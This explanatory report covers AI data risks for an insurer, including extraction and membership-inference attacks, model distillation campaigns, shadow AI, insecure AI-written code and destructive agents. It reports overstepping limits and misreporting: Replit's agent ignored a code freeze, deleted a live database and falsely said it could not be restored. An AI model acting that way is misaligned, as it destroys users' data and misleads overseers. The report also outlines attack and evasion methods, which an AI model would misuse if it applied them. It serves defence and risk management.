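Fine-tuning can make personal details easier to extract than they were from the original model, according to experiments cited in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026). One likely reason is that developers often train the model on a small set of records several times. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) describes recent evidence that the number of times a detail appears in the fine-tuning data also affects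 how easily it can be extracted. A customer whose phone number appears in forty emails is therefore more exposed than one who wrote once.

*CTIGuardian* (2025) tests an attacker who can only send prompts but has a copy of the fine-tuning documents with the sensitive details removed. The attacker sends the model the text around a missing detail, and the model may fill it in. An insurer could create this situation by sharing redacted claims with a research partner.

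An attacker can extract more data with access to both the fine-tuned model and the original. The method in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) uses differences between the two models' behaviour, and the fine-tuned model's confidence in its output, to work out what the fine-tuning added. It consistently beat earlier methods. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that research on extracting fine-tuning data often assumes that both models' parameters are public. If an insurer keeps its fine-tuned model behind a login, an attacker can't compare the two models.

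The insurer can test its own model before release. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a suitable test, run on two small models fine-tuned on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The researchers repeated certain emails a set number of times in the training data, then gave the models the text that came before a phone number. An attempt succeeded only if the model produced every digit correctly. The insurer could run a similar test by planting records of invented customers among the real ones. Some kinds of planted record reveal leaks better than others, so finding no leak with one kind is only mildly reassuring.

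### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training data. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on, so the attacker measures those probabilities and compares them with another model's, to allow for text that is easy to predict anyway. The attacker already has the record and learns only whether the developer used it, but this can still do harm. If the insurer fine-tunes a model on claims it suspects are fraudulent, someone with a copy of a man's claim could discover that the insurer suspected him.

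Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that most membership inference attacks on large pretrained models barely beat guessing. But an average can hide a serious leak. Suppose an attack identifies 20 records out of 1,000 with certainty and guesses at random on the other 980. It will be right about 510 times, an accuracy of only 51%, even though it fully exposes those 20 records. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* cites a 2026 result of this kind, in which average membership scores hid leaks concentrated in individual records.

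In a model inversion attack, the attacker reconstructs information instead of checking a record they already have. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues produced recognisable pictures of people from a face-recognition model, using only each person's name and the model's confidence scores.

A related attack matters more to an insurer with a retrieval store. Many search programs turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An attacker may be able to recover the text from these anonymous-looking lists. In 2023, Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly this way. The insurer should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the documents, even if it rents its model and never trains anything.

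### Safeguards in training

The most reliable safeguard is to leave sensitive records out of the training data. Software can remove names and account numbers, but it misses some. The remaining details can also identify a customer, as in an insurance claim from a vet in Whitby whose barn burned down. If an insurer only wants the model to write in a certain style, invented claims may work just as well as real ones.

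Removing duplicates also helps. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often, on average, as a passage that appeared once. The insurer has to look for near-copies too, because every reply in an email thread may quote the whole conversation. Another method, Goldfish Loss, leaves out random tokens when it calculates how to adjust the model. It reduces word-for-word memorisation, but *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* notes that it gives no formal guarantee.

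Differential privacy does give one. It adds randomness to training, so that the same data could produce many slightly different models. Let D be the training data and D' the same data with one record added or removed. M(D) is the model that training on D produces, and S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would reveal Anna's diagnosis when prompted. Training is differentially private if, for every choice of D, D' and S:

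Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D') in S] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the odds, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, usually far below one in a million for large datasets. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is negligible. If a model trained without Anna's record would have a 1% chance of revealing her diagnosis (by a lucky guess, say), a model trained with it has at most a 2.7% chance, because e^1 is about 2.7.

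Developers usually achieve this by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. In 2022, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It was right 90.2% of the time without differential privacy and 87.8% with ε = 6.7, so it made about a quarter more errors. With ε that high, the inequality rules out very little, because e^6.7 is about 800, although attacks in practice usually achieve much less than the bound allows. The loss of accuracy is greater when developers train a model from scratch. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025 with ε = 2, performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

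The guarantee normally applies to each record rather than each person. If Anna has made twelve claims and ε is 1 for each, the combined limit is 12, and e^12 is more than 160,000. To give Anna herself the original guarantee, the insurer would have to treat all her claims as a single record. Differential privacy also does not hide facts that many records share, such as the insurer's private rules for spotting fraud.

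### Retrieval instead of fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model uses the same parameters for every user, so it cannot restrict a memorised claim to the handler who is allowed to read it. Retrieval can restrict access if the search program filters passages by each user's rights. Deletion is also easier with retrieval. Once the insurer removes a file from the store and clears any saved copies, the assistant can no longer quote it, whereas reliably removing a file from a fine-tuned model generally requires retraining it.

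This makes retrieval the better choice for most confidential records, but only if the permissions are right. *Beyond Data Privacy* warns that attackers can extract text from a private retrieval store just by sending prompts. Per-user filtering limits attackers to the documents their account can read, but that gives little protection if they have taken over the account of a manager who can read everything. They would then get current documents in full, whereas a fine-tuned model might have given them fragments mixed with made-up text. Prompt injection can also expose whatever the search program has fetched.

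Retrieval also sends confidential passages to the model supplier with each request. An insurer avoids this if it fine-tunes a model and runs it on its own servers, so it might reasonably prefer fine-tuning for a small team whose members are all allowed to read the same records.

### Copying a model through its answers

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Done without permission, it gives a competitor some of a model's abilities without most of the research cost, but normally not the parameters. (In 2024, Carlini and colleagues did recover one complete layer of two OpenAI models for under $20.)

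In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic complained of organised copying by Chinese companies, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave counts for five of them.

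| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Approximate daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

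The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly collected them by reselling access through a shell company. Three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar claims that month in a joint advisory that also named StepFun. Ruberry (2026) reports that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

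Moonshot had already denied copying. Huang Zhenxin, a Moonshot executive, attributed the progress of its Kimi K3 model to the company's own architecture, as quoted by 林 (2026) in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*. After a White House official said that K3 drew on Anthropic's Fable, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had come out only 15 days before K3, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported an earlier accusation in June. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were also silent at first about the agencies' advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

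China's Ministry of Commerce responded on the industry's behalf in July, dismissing the claims as lacking evidence and adding that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

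The 15-day argument is good against the idea that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but weaker against the agencies' wider claim, because they also list older Claude and GPT models, and a developer can add copied examples late in training. An original architecture doesn't settle the matter either, because it doesn't show what data the model was trained on. On the other side, Anthropic competes with these companies, and its counts measure the traffic it attributes to them, not how much their models improved. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence in July, before the more detailed September accusations. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, thought that distillation could not explain its performance.

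### Detecting bulk querying

A limit on each account does little against someone who copies a model through thousands of accounts. In the June accusation, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days to almost 25,000 accounts run by people affiliated with Alibaba. That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy employee could easily produce. The 28.8 million exchanges overlap with the September count, so the two should not be added.

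Developers therefore look for patterns across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and sharing information between companies. The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, but after a false alarm, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together, and it asks some users to prove their identity. Claude also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, because the full text is valuable for training. These measures seem to have some effect. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to another company's model and the older Claude Opus 4.6, whose safeguards it considered weaker. But another company tested more than 12,000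 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

An insurer that sells brokers access to its own claims model can set request limits more easily because it knows its customers. A broker who handles 300 claims a month has no reason to send 30,000 requests, so the insurer can base each broker's limit on the number of claims they handle. It can also return answers without probabilities, which makes membership inference and extraction slower.

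Copying a model can also expose the data of organisations that only rent one. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved exchanges for training. By Anthropic's count, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One of its users, an engineer, had included internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies. Buying access directly from a developer avoids resellers that store and sell conversations, but it would not have protected this engineer, who believed he was using Moonshot's own model.

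## Staff who expose data to AI tools or trust their output too far

The engineer in the Moonshot case typed working passwords into a chat to get his work done, not because an attacker made him. If a claims handler at the insurer, behind with her letters, pastes a customer's 40-page medical report into a free chatbot and asks for a summary, she exposes confidential data to a company with which the insurer has no contract. If the summary leaves out a diagnosis and she rejects the claim without opening the report, she has also trusted the output too far.

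Exposing data to AI tools and trusting their output too far need different safeguards. An insurance employee might paste a medical report into an outside chatbot and get back a summary that leaves out a diagnosis. Blocking the chatbot would keep the report inside the company, but the insurer's own assistant could leave out the same diagnosis. Checking the summary against the report would catch the omission, but by then the report would already have left the company.

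### What happens to pasted text

The provider's servers store the report in the chat history of the handler's personal account. The insurer cannot see the account or delete the report, and the handler can still open it if she leaves for a competitor. If she deletes the chat, the provider normally erases its copy some weeks later (OpenAI's stated period has been 30 days).

The provider may also train on the text. Providers usually promise business customers that they will not, but people with personal accounts often have to opt out. In 2025 Anthropic began asking personal account users whether it could train on their chats, and it extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Training is probably a smaller danger than storage, since anyone who gets into the stored chat can read the text without having to extract it from a model.

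Many chatbots also let users share a conversation as a web page. In July 2025 Fast Company found nearly 4,500 such ChatGPT pages in Google's search results, some with personal details. The users had ticked a box that made the chat discoverable, apparently without realising what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option within days and worked with search engines to remove the pages, but a researcher had already copied about 100,000 of them. In August Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok's share button came with no warning that search engines could list the page.

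Courts can also get access to stored chats. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The order lasted until September and did not cover OpenAI's Enterprise customers. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a 2026 US ruling, *United States v. Heppner*, that legal privilege did not protect the case strategy a defendant had entered into a consumer AI assistant. If a handler pastes a solicitor's advice on a disputed claim into such an assistant, the claimant's lawyers might similarly argue that privilege does not protect it, although other courts need not agree.

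The provider can also expose the text by accident, as DeepSeek and 302.ai did.

A business account reduces most of these dangers. The contract can bar the provider from training on the text and require it to delete the text sooner, and the insurer's administrators can switch off shared links and close the account of anyone who leaves. An intruder in the provider's systems could still find the text, and a court could still order the insurer or the provider to hand it over.

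### Samsung and Community Bank

The best-known exposure happened at Samsung's semiconductor division, which allowed staff to use ChatGPT in March 2023. Within about twenty days, three engineers had submitted confidential material. One pasted source code to fix a bug, another pasted code for detecting defective equipment, and the third submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. Samsung first limited the length of prompts and then, by early May, banned generative AI tools. Bello and Hastings point out that Samsung had authorised ChatGPT, although people often cite this as a case of shadow AI. The engineers' mistake was submitting confidential data, so a list of approved tools would not have prevented it.

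In May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that an unauthorised AI application had handled customer information. CB Financial Services, the bank's parent company, reported the internal incident to the US financial regulator in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The bank discovered it on 5 May, and the exposed data included names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth. Accounts and payments kept working, and the company expected no material financial effect, but on 7 May it judged the incident material because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. *Cybersecurity 8-K Filed for ‘Shadow AI’* (Ervine, 2026) describes this as the first such filing over shadow AI.

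Some later accounts are more detailed than the filing. Bello and Hastings write that an employee used a personal account and device, and that the bank then blocked unapproved AI sites. In the filing, the company gives neither detail and promises only stronger controls and monitoring. Ervine writes that the person responsible was "presumably" an employee. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the company did not disclose the application or the number of customers affected. The company also does not state in the filing whether any outsider read the data. Even so, the bank had to hire outside investigators, notify customers and answer to its regulators.

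### How common exposure is

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's yearly report on data breaches, found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Regular use means opening an AI platform at least once every 15 days. This widely quoted figure includes AI that the employer has approved, but many people have misread it as a measure of unapproved "shadow AI". Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), described the increase as a tripling of shadow AI to 45%. An employer that gave everyone an approved assistant would raise the figure while probably reducing shadow AI.

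Another Verizon figure relates more closely to shadow AI. Among AI users on company devices, 67% used non-company accounts, down from 72% a year earlier. If that share also holds among regular users, about 30% of employees (0.45 × 0.67) regularly used AI through a non-company account, compared with 11% the year before (0.15 × 0.72). On this estimate, the number of people using such accounts rose sharply even though their share of AI users fell. The estimate is rough because the two percentages may not cover the same people. Some of these users will also never have typed anything confidential. Verizon covered incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, so the figures are more than a year old.

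Verizon's evidence on what people submit to AI tools comes from data-loss filters, which inspect text and files as they leave a device. In about 858,000 events involving generative AI, source code was by far the most common type of data, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2% of events. Source code may rank so high partly because developers use AI heavily and filters recognise code easily.

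ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports different results from the security company Netskope, which found that regulated data, such as health and financial records, made up 54% of policy violations. Both companies' findings can be right if they sort data differently. For example, Verizon could count a spreadsheet of patients as structured data, while Netskope could count it as regulated data. Netskope also found fewer people using personal accounts, at 47% of generative AI users, some of whom also used approved tools.

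Staff can expose data to AI tools without pasting anything. In the average company in Verizon's data, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect the contents of the pages a person visits, which could include a customer's claim on an internal site.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work. Free public tools were more common (70%) than tools from the employer (42%). In the same survey, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The 61% is a poor measure of rule-breaking, because employees may also hide legitimate use, for instance to get the credit for a well-written letter. But an employer who relies on asking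 staff what they use will probably get an incomplete answer.

### Why staff use unapproved tools

Researchers had studied unapproved software at work, or shadow IT, for more than a decade before chatbots arrived. The main explanation, as summarised by Canale and Soulis, is that departments need tools sooner than the central IT team can supply them, and cloud services made it easy to do without that team. Employees who use shadow IT are rarely malicious. A review of 107 studies concluded that heads of IT vastly underestimate how much of it their companies have. Another study followed 27 unapproved systems after their discovery. Organisations phased some out, replaced others and kept the rest under proper management, so some evidently met a real need.

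For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 managers and specialists at 27 Australian water, energy and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026. All but one of the organisations reported shadow AI, the use of AI tools without the employer's approval, mostly for drafting, summarising and research. Staff wanted to save time, and the public tools were free and already on their phones. Approved alternatives cost money and were slow to arrive, especially at companies that plan five years ahead. Some employees took their executives' enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment.

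In several organisations, the line between approved and unapproved AI use was unclear. Software suppliers had switched on AI features in products that the organisations had approved years earlier. Staff used approved tools, with data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. Some administrators, whose job includes controlling what others install, were installing AI tools without approval.

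The organisations had found engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions in public chatbots. Interviewees mostly called these incidents minor, though at least one was a privacy breach. As senior people describing their own organisations, they had some reason to play incidents down, and they could report only those that somebody had noticed.

### Whether bans work

Bello and Hastings appear to have put a number on the failure of bans. Their model scores five levels of governance, from a bare ban at level 1 to a full set of technical controls at level 5. In simplified form, the gap that remains in an organisation's protection is

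gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × share of controls in use)

where the share is out of seven kinds of technical control, such as data-loss filters and web gateways (which block chosen websites). The 0.77 depends on an assumption that only a quarter of what existing frameworks cover is enforceable on accounts that employees own. With three of the seven controls the gap falls to about 0.47, and with all seven to 0.08.

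The model assumes that a ban includes none of the seven controls, so the gap stays at 0.77 whatever bans achieve in practice. Few real bans consist only of an announcement. A company that also blocks AI sites is using a web gateway, which would reduce the gap to about 0.67 by the same formula. Bello and Hastings state that their model is not empirical, but Canale and Soulis cite it as a finding that bans alone do not solve the problem.

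The Australian interviews are better evidence, though still weak. The one organisation that reported no shadow AI attributed this to having comprehensively blocked public tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. It may be right, but its staff may also be using AI on their own phones, where the company cannot see them. Interviewees elsewhere worried about this, and one remarked that anybody can photograph a screen.

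How well a block works probably depends on the data, since a handler can photograph a one-page letter in seconds but nobody is likely to photograph 5,000 lines of source code. A block also stops people who would not bother to get round it. But the employer can no longer see any use that continues, and cannot talk to the people involved. Blocking a single product is easier because staff have alternatives. All 27 organisations blocked DeepSeek, following government advice.

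Several of them supplied an approved tool before restricting the public ones. This order seems the most sensible for the insurer, although no controlled study appears to have compared it with an immediate ban.

### Finding unapproved agents

A company that monitors web traffic can often see when an employee opens a chatbot, but an unapproved agent is harder to find. It can be a script of a few dozen lines that runs on the employee's computer with the employee's access rights. None of the Australian interviewees knew of any in their organisations. But Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one MCP server. Software developers are not typical of staff at a water company, and some of those servers may have been approved. Still, the interviewees may have missed agents that nobody was looking for.

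Agents are hard to detect by their behaviour because ordinary software behaves in similar ways. An agent keeps a connection to an outside server and runs commands on the computer. When a developer installs a package, the installer also downloads files from a server and runs the commands that come with them.

Canale and Soulis make the point with what they call behavioural twins. Suppose that program a asks a model what to do next and runs the commands it receives, while program b does exactly the same with an ordinary web service. Let β stand for everything a detector can observe about what a program does, leaving out the names of the program and of the service it contacts. For any detector f that uses only β:

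if β(a) = β(b), then f(a) = f(b)

The detector must flag both programs or neither, so it either raises a false alarm or misses the agent. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this is trivially true, and it applies only to exact twins. A detector that also measured the timing of messages might separate real agents from real scripts, but Canale and Soulis did not test one.

Their own program, Agent Detector, uses identity as well as behaviour to find AI agents. Every hour it checks which programs are connected to known AI services and whether those programs run commands. It also looks for traces of agents in settings files, installed software and the computer's record of programs that have run. It does not read chats or block anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge.

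Agent Detector was tested on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI components and 9 ordinary workloads, and each test was repeated five times. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every twin, while Agent Detector flagged none and found every agent in most of the runs. It did worse with agents that worked intermittently, which a single scan caught only about one time in three. This is because some AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and Windows keeps a record of the name a program looked up for only one to five minutes. If scans were independent, eight hourly scans would have a 96% chance of finding such an agent (1 − (2/3)^8), but an agent that ran once for ten seconds would probably escape all eight. The detector also missed agents inside a Linux environment on the same computer and agents that reached a model through an unlisted relay, so an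 employee could use either route to hide an agent.

Agents can write scripts and set up other agents, so detection would matter more if they began to multiply. Canale and Soulis show that the total grows exponentially if these scripts and agents create new ones faster than the organisation removes them. To use invented figures, suppose the insurer has 100 unapproved scripts and agents, which create new ones at 8% a month while it removes 5% a month. The total then grows by 3% a month and doubles in about two years. The example is a reason to start counting these scripts and agents, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody has measured how fast they really multiply.

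### Safeguards against exposure

An approved tool reduces exposure only if staff are willing to use it instead of a public one. Interviewees in Australia said that approved tools reduced the risk but did not fully replace public ones, partly because people were used to ChatGPT and partly because the approved tool lacked features they wanted. Before buying an approved tool, the insurer could ask a few handlers to do the same ten tasks with it and with a public one. With an approved tool, Samsung's engineers could still have pasted the same material, but a contract would have covered it.

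Data-loss filters look for patterns such as account numbers, sensitivity labels on files, or passages from known confidential documents. They can block the text or warn the sender. One Australian operator's filter produced more than 1,300 alerts in a month, which would take about 108 hours to investigate at five minutes each. Filters raise many false alarms. They also miss many leaks, because a filter on a work laptop doesn't monitor personal phones and may not detect a confidential plan that an employee describes in her own words.

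Verizon's data contributors report that a small group of people usually commits a large share of policy violations, so the insurer could also use the alerts to identify the ten handlers who trigger the most and ask what they were trying to do. Their answers would probably show which features its approved tool lacks.

Staff also need to know which data they may use where. Interviewees blamed many incidents on employees who did not realise that something was sensitive. A short table would help more than a long policy:

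| Class of data | Example at the insurer | Where staff may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Published policy wordings | Any AI tool |
| Internal | Training slides, draft procedures | Approved tools |
| Customer | Claims, medical reports | The claims assistant only |
| Secret | Passwords and keys | No AI tool |

Some cases don't fit neatly into any one row of the table. A claims handler may think that a claim stops being customer data once she deletes the name, but a vet in Whitby whose barn burned down would still be easy to identify. The table needs an example like this and the name of someone to ask.

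Nearly all the Australian organisations relied on training and awareness, but their courses rarely mentioned unapproved tools. Evidence that training reduces exposure to AI tools is scarce, and results for other security training are discouraging. In an eight-month trial with about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital group, Ho and colleagues (2025) found that training reduced failures in simulated phishing tests by only 1.7%. Employees who paste data into AI tools know what they are doing, unlike those deceived by phishing, so a clear rule might work better. The insurer could test this by training half its teams a month before the others and comparing the two groups' filter alerts.

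### Overtrust at work

A data-loss filter does not stop staff from trusting AI output too much. Bello and Hastings point out that nothing confidential left the office of the New York lawyer who filed ChatGPT's invented cases, so a filter would have had nothing to catch. Overtrust is common. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI.

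In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to give a convincing but wrong answer. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those given GPT-4 alone and 60% of those also given a short training session on using it. Current models might well solve that problem, but the training result suggests that a course on how to get more out of AI can make people rely on it more.

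Better models make fewer mistakes, but that makes it harder for staff to keep checking. Suppose a claims handler reads 30 summaries a day. If one in 20 contains an error, she finds more than one a day and stays alert. If one in 2,000 does, she would have to check carefully for about 67 working days to find one, and she will probably stop before then. The insurer could fully check the summaries used for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as rejecting a large claim, and check a sample of the rest.

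### Insecure AI-written code

Researchers have studied overtrust most closely in programming, where they can test the result for flaws. Developers usually accept AI-written code once they have run it and it seems to work. This does not reveal a missing access check, because the developer is looking at her own records. For example, Moltbook worked well for its users while its database was open to strangers.

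The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete 89 programming scenarios and found flaws in about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave 47 participants security-related tasks to solve with or without an assistant. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code overall and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more effort into wording their requests produced fewer flaws. Sandoval and colleagues found a milder effect among 58 students in *Lost at C* (2023), where those with an assistant made at most 10% more critical security errors than those without.

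Flaws remained common in later tests. In 2025 the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results. That December, Zhao and colleagues published a harder test in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, using 200 feature requests from real open-source projects. An agent using Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of the requests, but its code was both working and secure for only 10.5% of them.

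These percentages depend heavily on the tasks. Pearce and colleagues, Veracode, and Zhao and colleagues all chose tasks where flaws were likely, whereas Del Orbe and colleagues used neutral prompts on old models and measured a flaw rate of only 3.5%. None of the figures describes the models of late 2026, which are much better at programming. The evidence on users' confidence is even older and comes from small groups, so it is unclear whether developers are still as overconfident as they were in 2023.

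Alenezi's (2026) review, *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, attributes the problem to both vulnerable code and overconfident acceptance of it. He recommends writing down what a program must and must not do, including its security rules, and checking generated code against that. He cites an enterprise case study in which such rules reduced security defects by 73%. One case study is weak evidence of how another company would fare, but the method gives reviewers definite criteria to check against.

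Mandatory review is the usual safeguard, but it is harder to sustain when developers program faster. Alenezi also cites an experiment with 151 participants in which AI reduced the median time for a programming task by 30.7%. If developers used all the time they saved to write more code, they would produce about 44% more (1 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 1.44). The same reviewers would then have to let changes queue or spend less time on each one.

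Reviewers missed flaws long before AI. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues had 30 developers review a small web application, and none found all the known vulnerabilities. But the wording of the request seems to matter a great deal. Braz and colleagues (2022) found in an experiment with 150 developers that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further benefit.

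The insurer could therefore require a second person to approve any change that affects logins, access rights or payments. That person would have to answer a specific question, such as whether one customer could see another's claim. Automated scanners and a second model can check other changes for common flaws. For changes to access rights, the reviewer should also run the two-account test that could have caught McHire's flaw, since its result does not depend on anyone's confidence in the code.

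## Agents that do damage without an attacker

An agent's actions take effect immediately, whereas a flaw in AI-written code does no harm until somebody runs the code, so reviewers have time to find it. Suppose the insurer tells its claims assistant to remove duplicate customer records before an audit. The assistant finds 900 pairs with the same name and address and deletes one record from each pair, including the records of 40 fathers whose sons share their names. No attacker was involved, and the assistant did roughly what the insurer asked. An administrator had given the assistant's account permission to delete records, and nobody had made sure that the insurer could recover them.

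Agents have caused losses without an attacker by deleting, publishing and paying. Wang and colleagues list coding agents that posted internal screenshots on public code sites under employees' accounts, and an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet that mixed up units and gave away tokens worth about $441,000. OWASP calls the underlying weakness excessive agency, meaning that an agent can do more than its task requires.

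An instruction not to use a permission can even disappear partway through a task. One user told an AI personal assistant to only suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that left out this instruction, and the assistant deleted more than 200 emails.

### Replit and SaaStr's database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app by describing what he wanted to an AI agent from Replit. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, eleven warnings in capital letters had no effect on the agent.

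The freeze existed only as text in the model's input, and according to SaaStr, Replit's platform had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit also kept development and live data in a single database, which the agent could change. Lemkin's team had assumed the two were in separate databases.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when queries came back empty. A model generates such explanations in the same way as any other text, so they are poor evidence of what went wrong. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself. The Stack argued that the affair was overblown, partly because Lemkin had so readily accepted the agent's claim. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the claim.

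Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began giving each app separate development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. It also announced a planning mode that lets the agent discuss changes but not make them. SaaStr doubts that this mode amounts to a real code freeze, but separate databases would have protected the records whether or not the agent obeyed the freeze.

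Replit was responsible for most of the human error because it made a shared database the default for customers who often weren't programmers. Lemkin erred by keeping real business data in an app that an agent was still rebuilding.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs online courses at DataTalks.Club, made more of the decisions himself, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform. This program creates and deletes servers, databases and networks from a written description. It records what it has created in a state file and treats anything missing from that file as if it did not exist.

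Claude Code recommended keeping the new website separate from the course platform. Grigorev combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform started to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new components, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of components. He did not notice that the agent then replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent next proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates, and he let it run. Because the old state file was in place, the command deleted the course platform, including two and a half years of students' work, rather than the duplicates. The automatic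 backups disappeared along with the database.

Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One of the restored tables had 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake led to the duplicates, but on its own it would only have left Grigorev with some unnecessary servers. He blames himself for letting the agent run commands he should have checked, for relying on backups he had not fully tested, and for making the database too easy to delete.

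### How often incidents have no attacker

Wang and colleagues collected 253 reports of incidents involving agents, first published between January 2025 and October 2026. They checked the reports against the most detailed sources available, corrected 76 and found that the sources contradicted two. According to the headline of one of those two, an agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

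The study included 199 incidents in which an action chosen by the agent led to the harm or served an attacker. Of these, 72 caused harm in real use, most often data loss (32 cases). There was no attacker in 62 of the 72, and only two were prompt injections. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injections. The remaining 38 incidents came from developers' own evaluations and from reports on attack campaigns.

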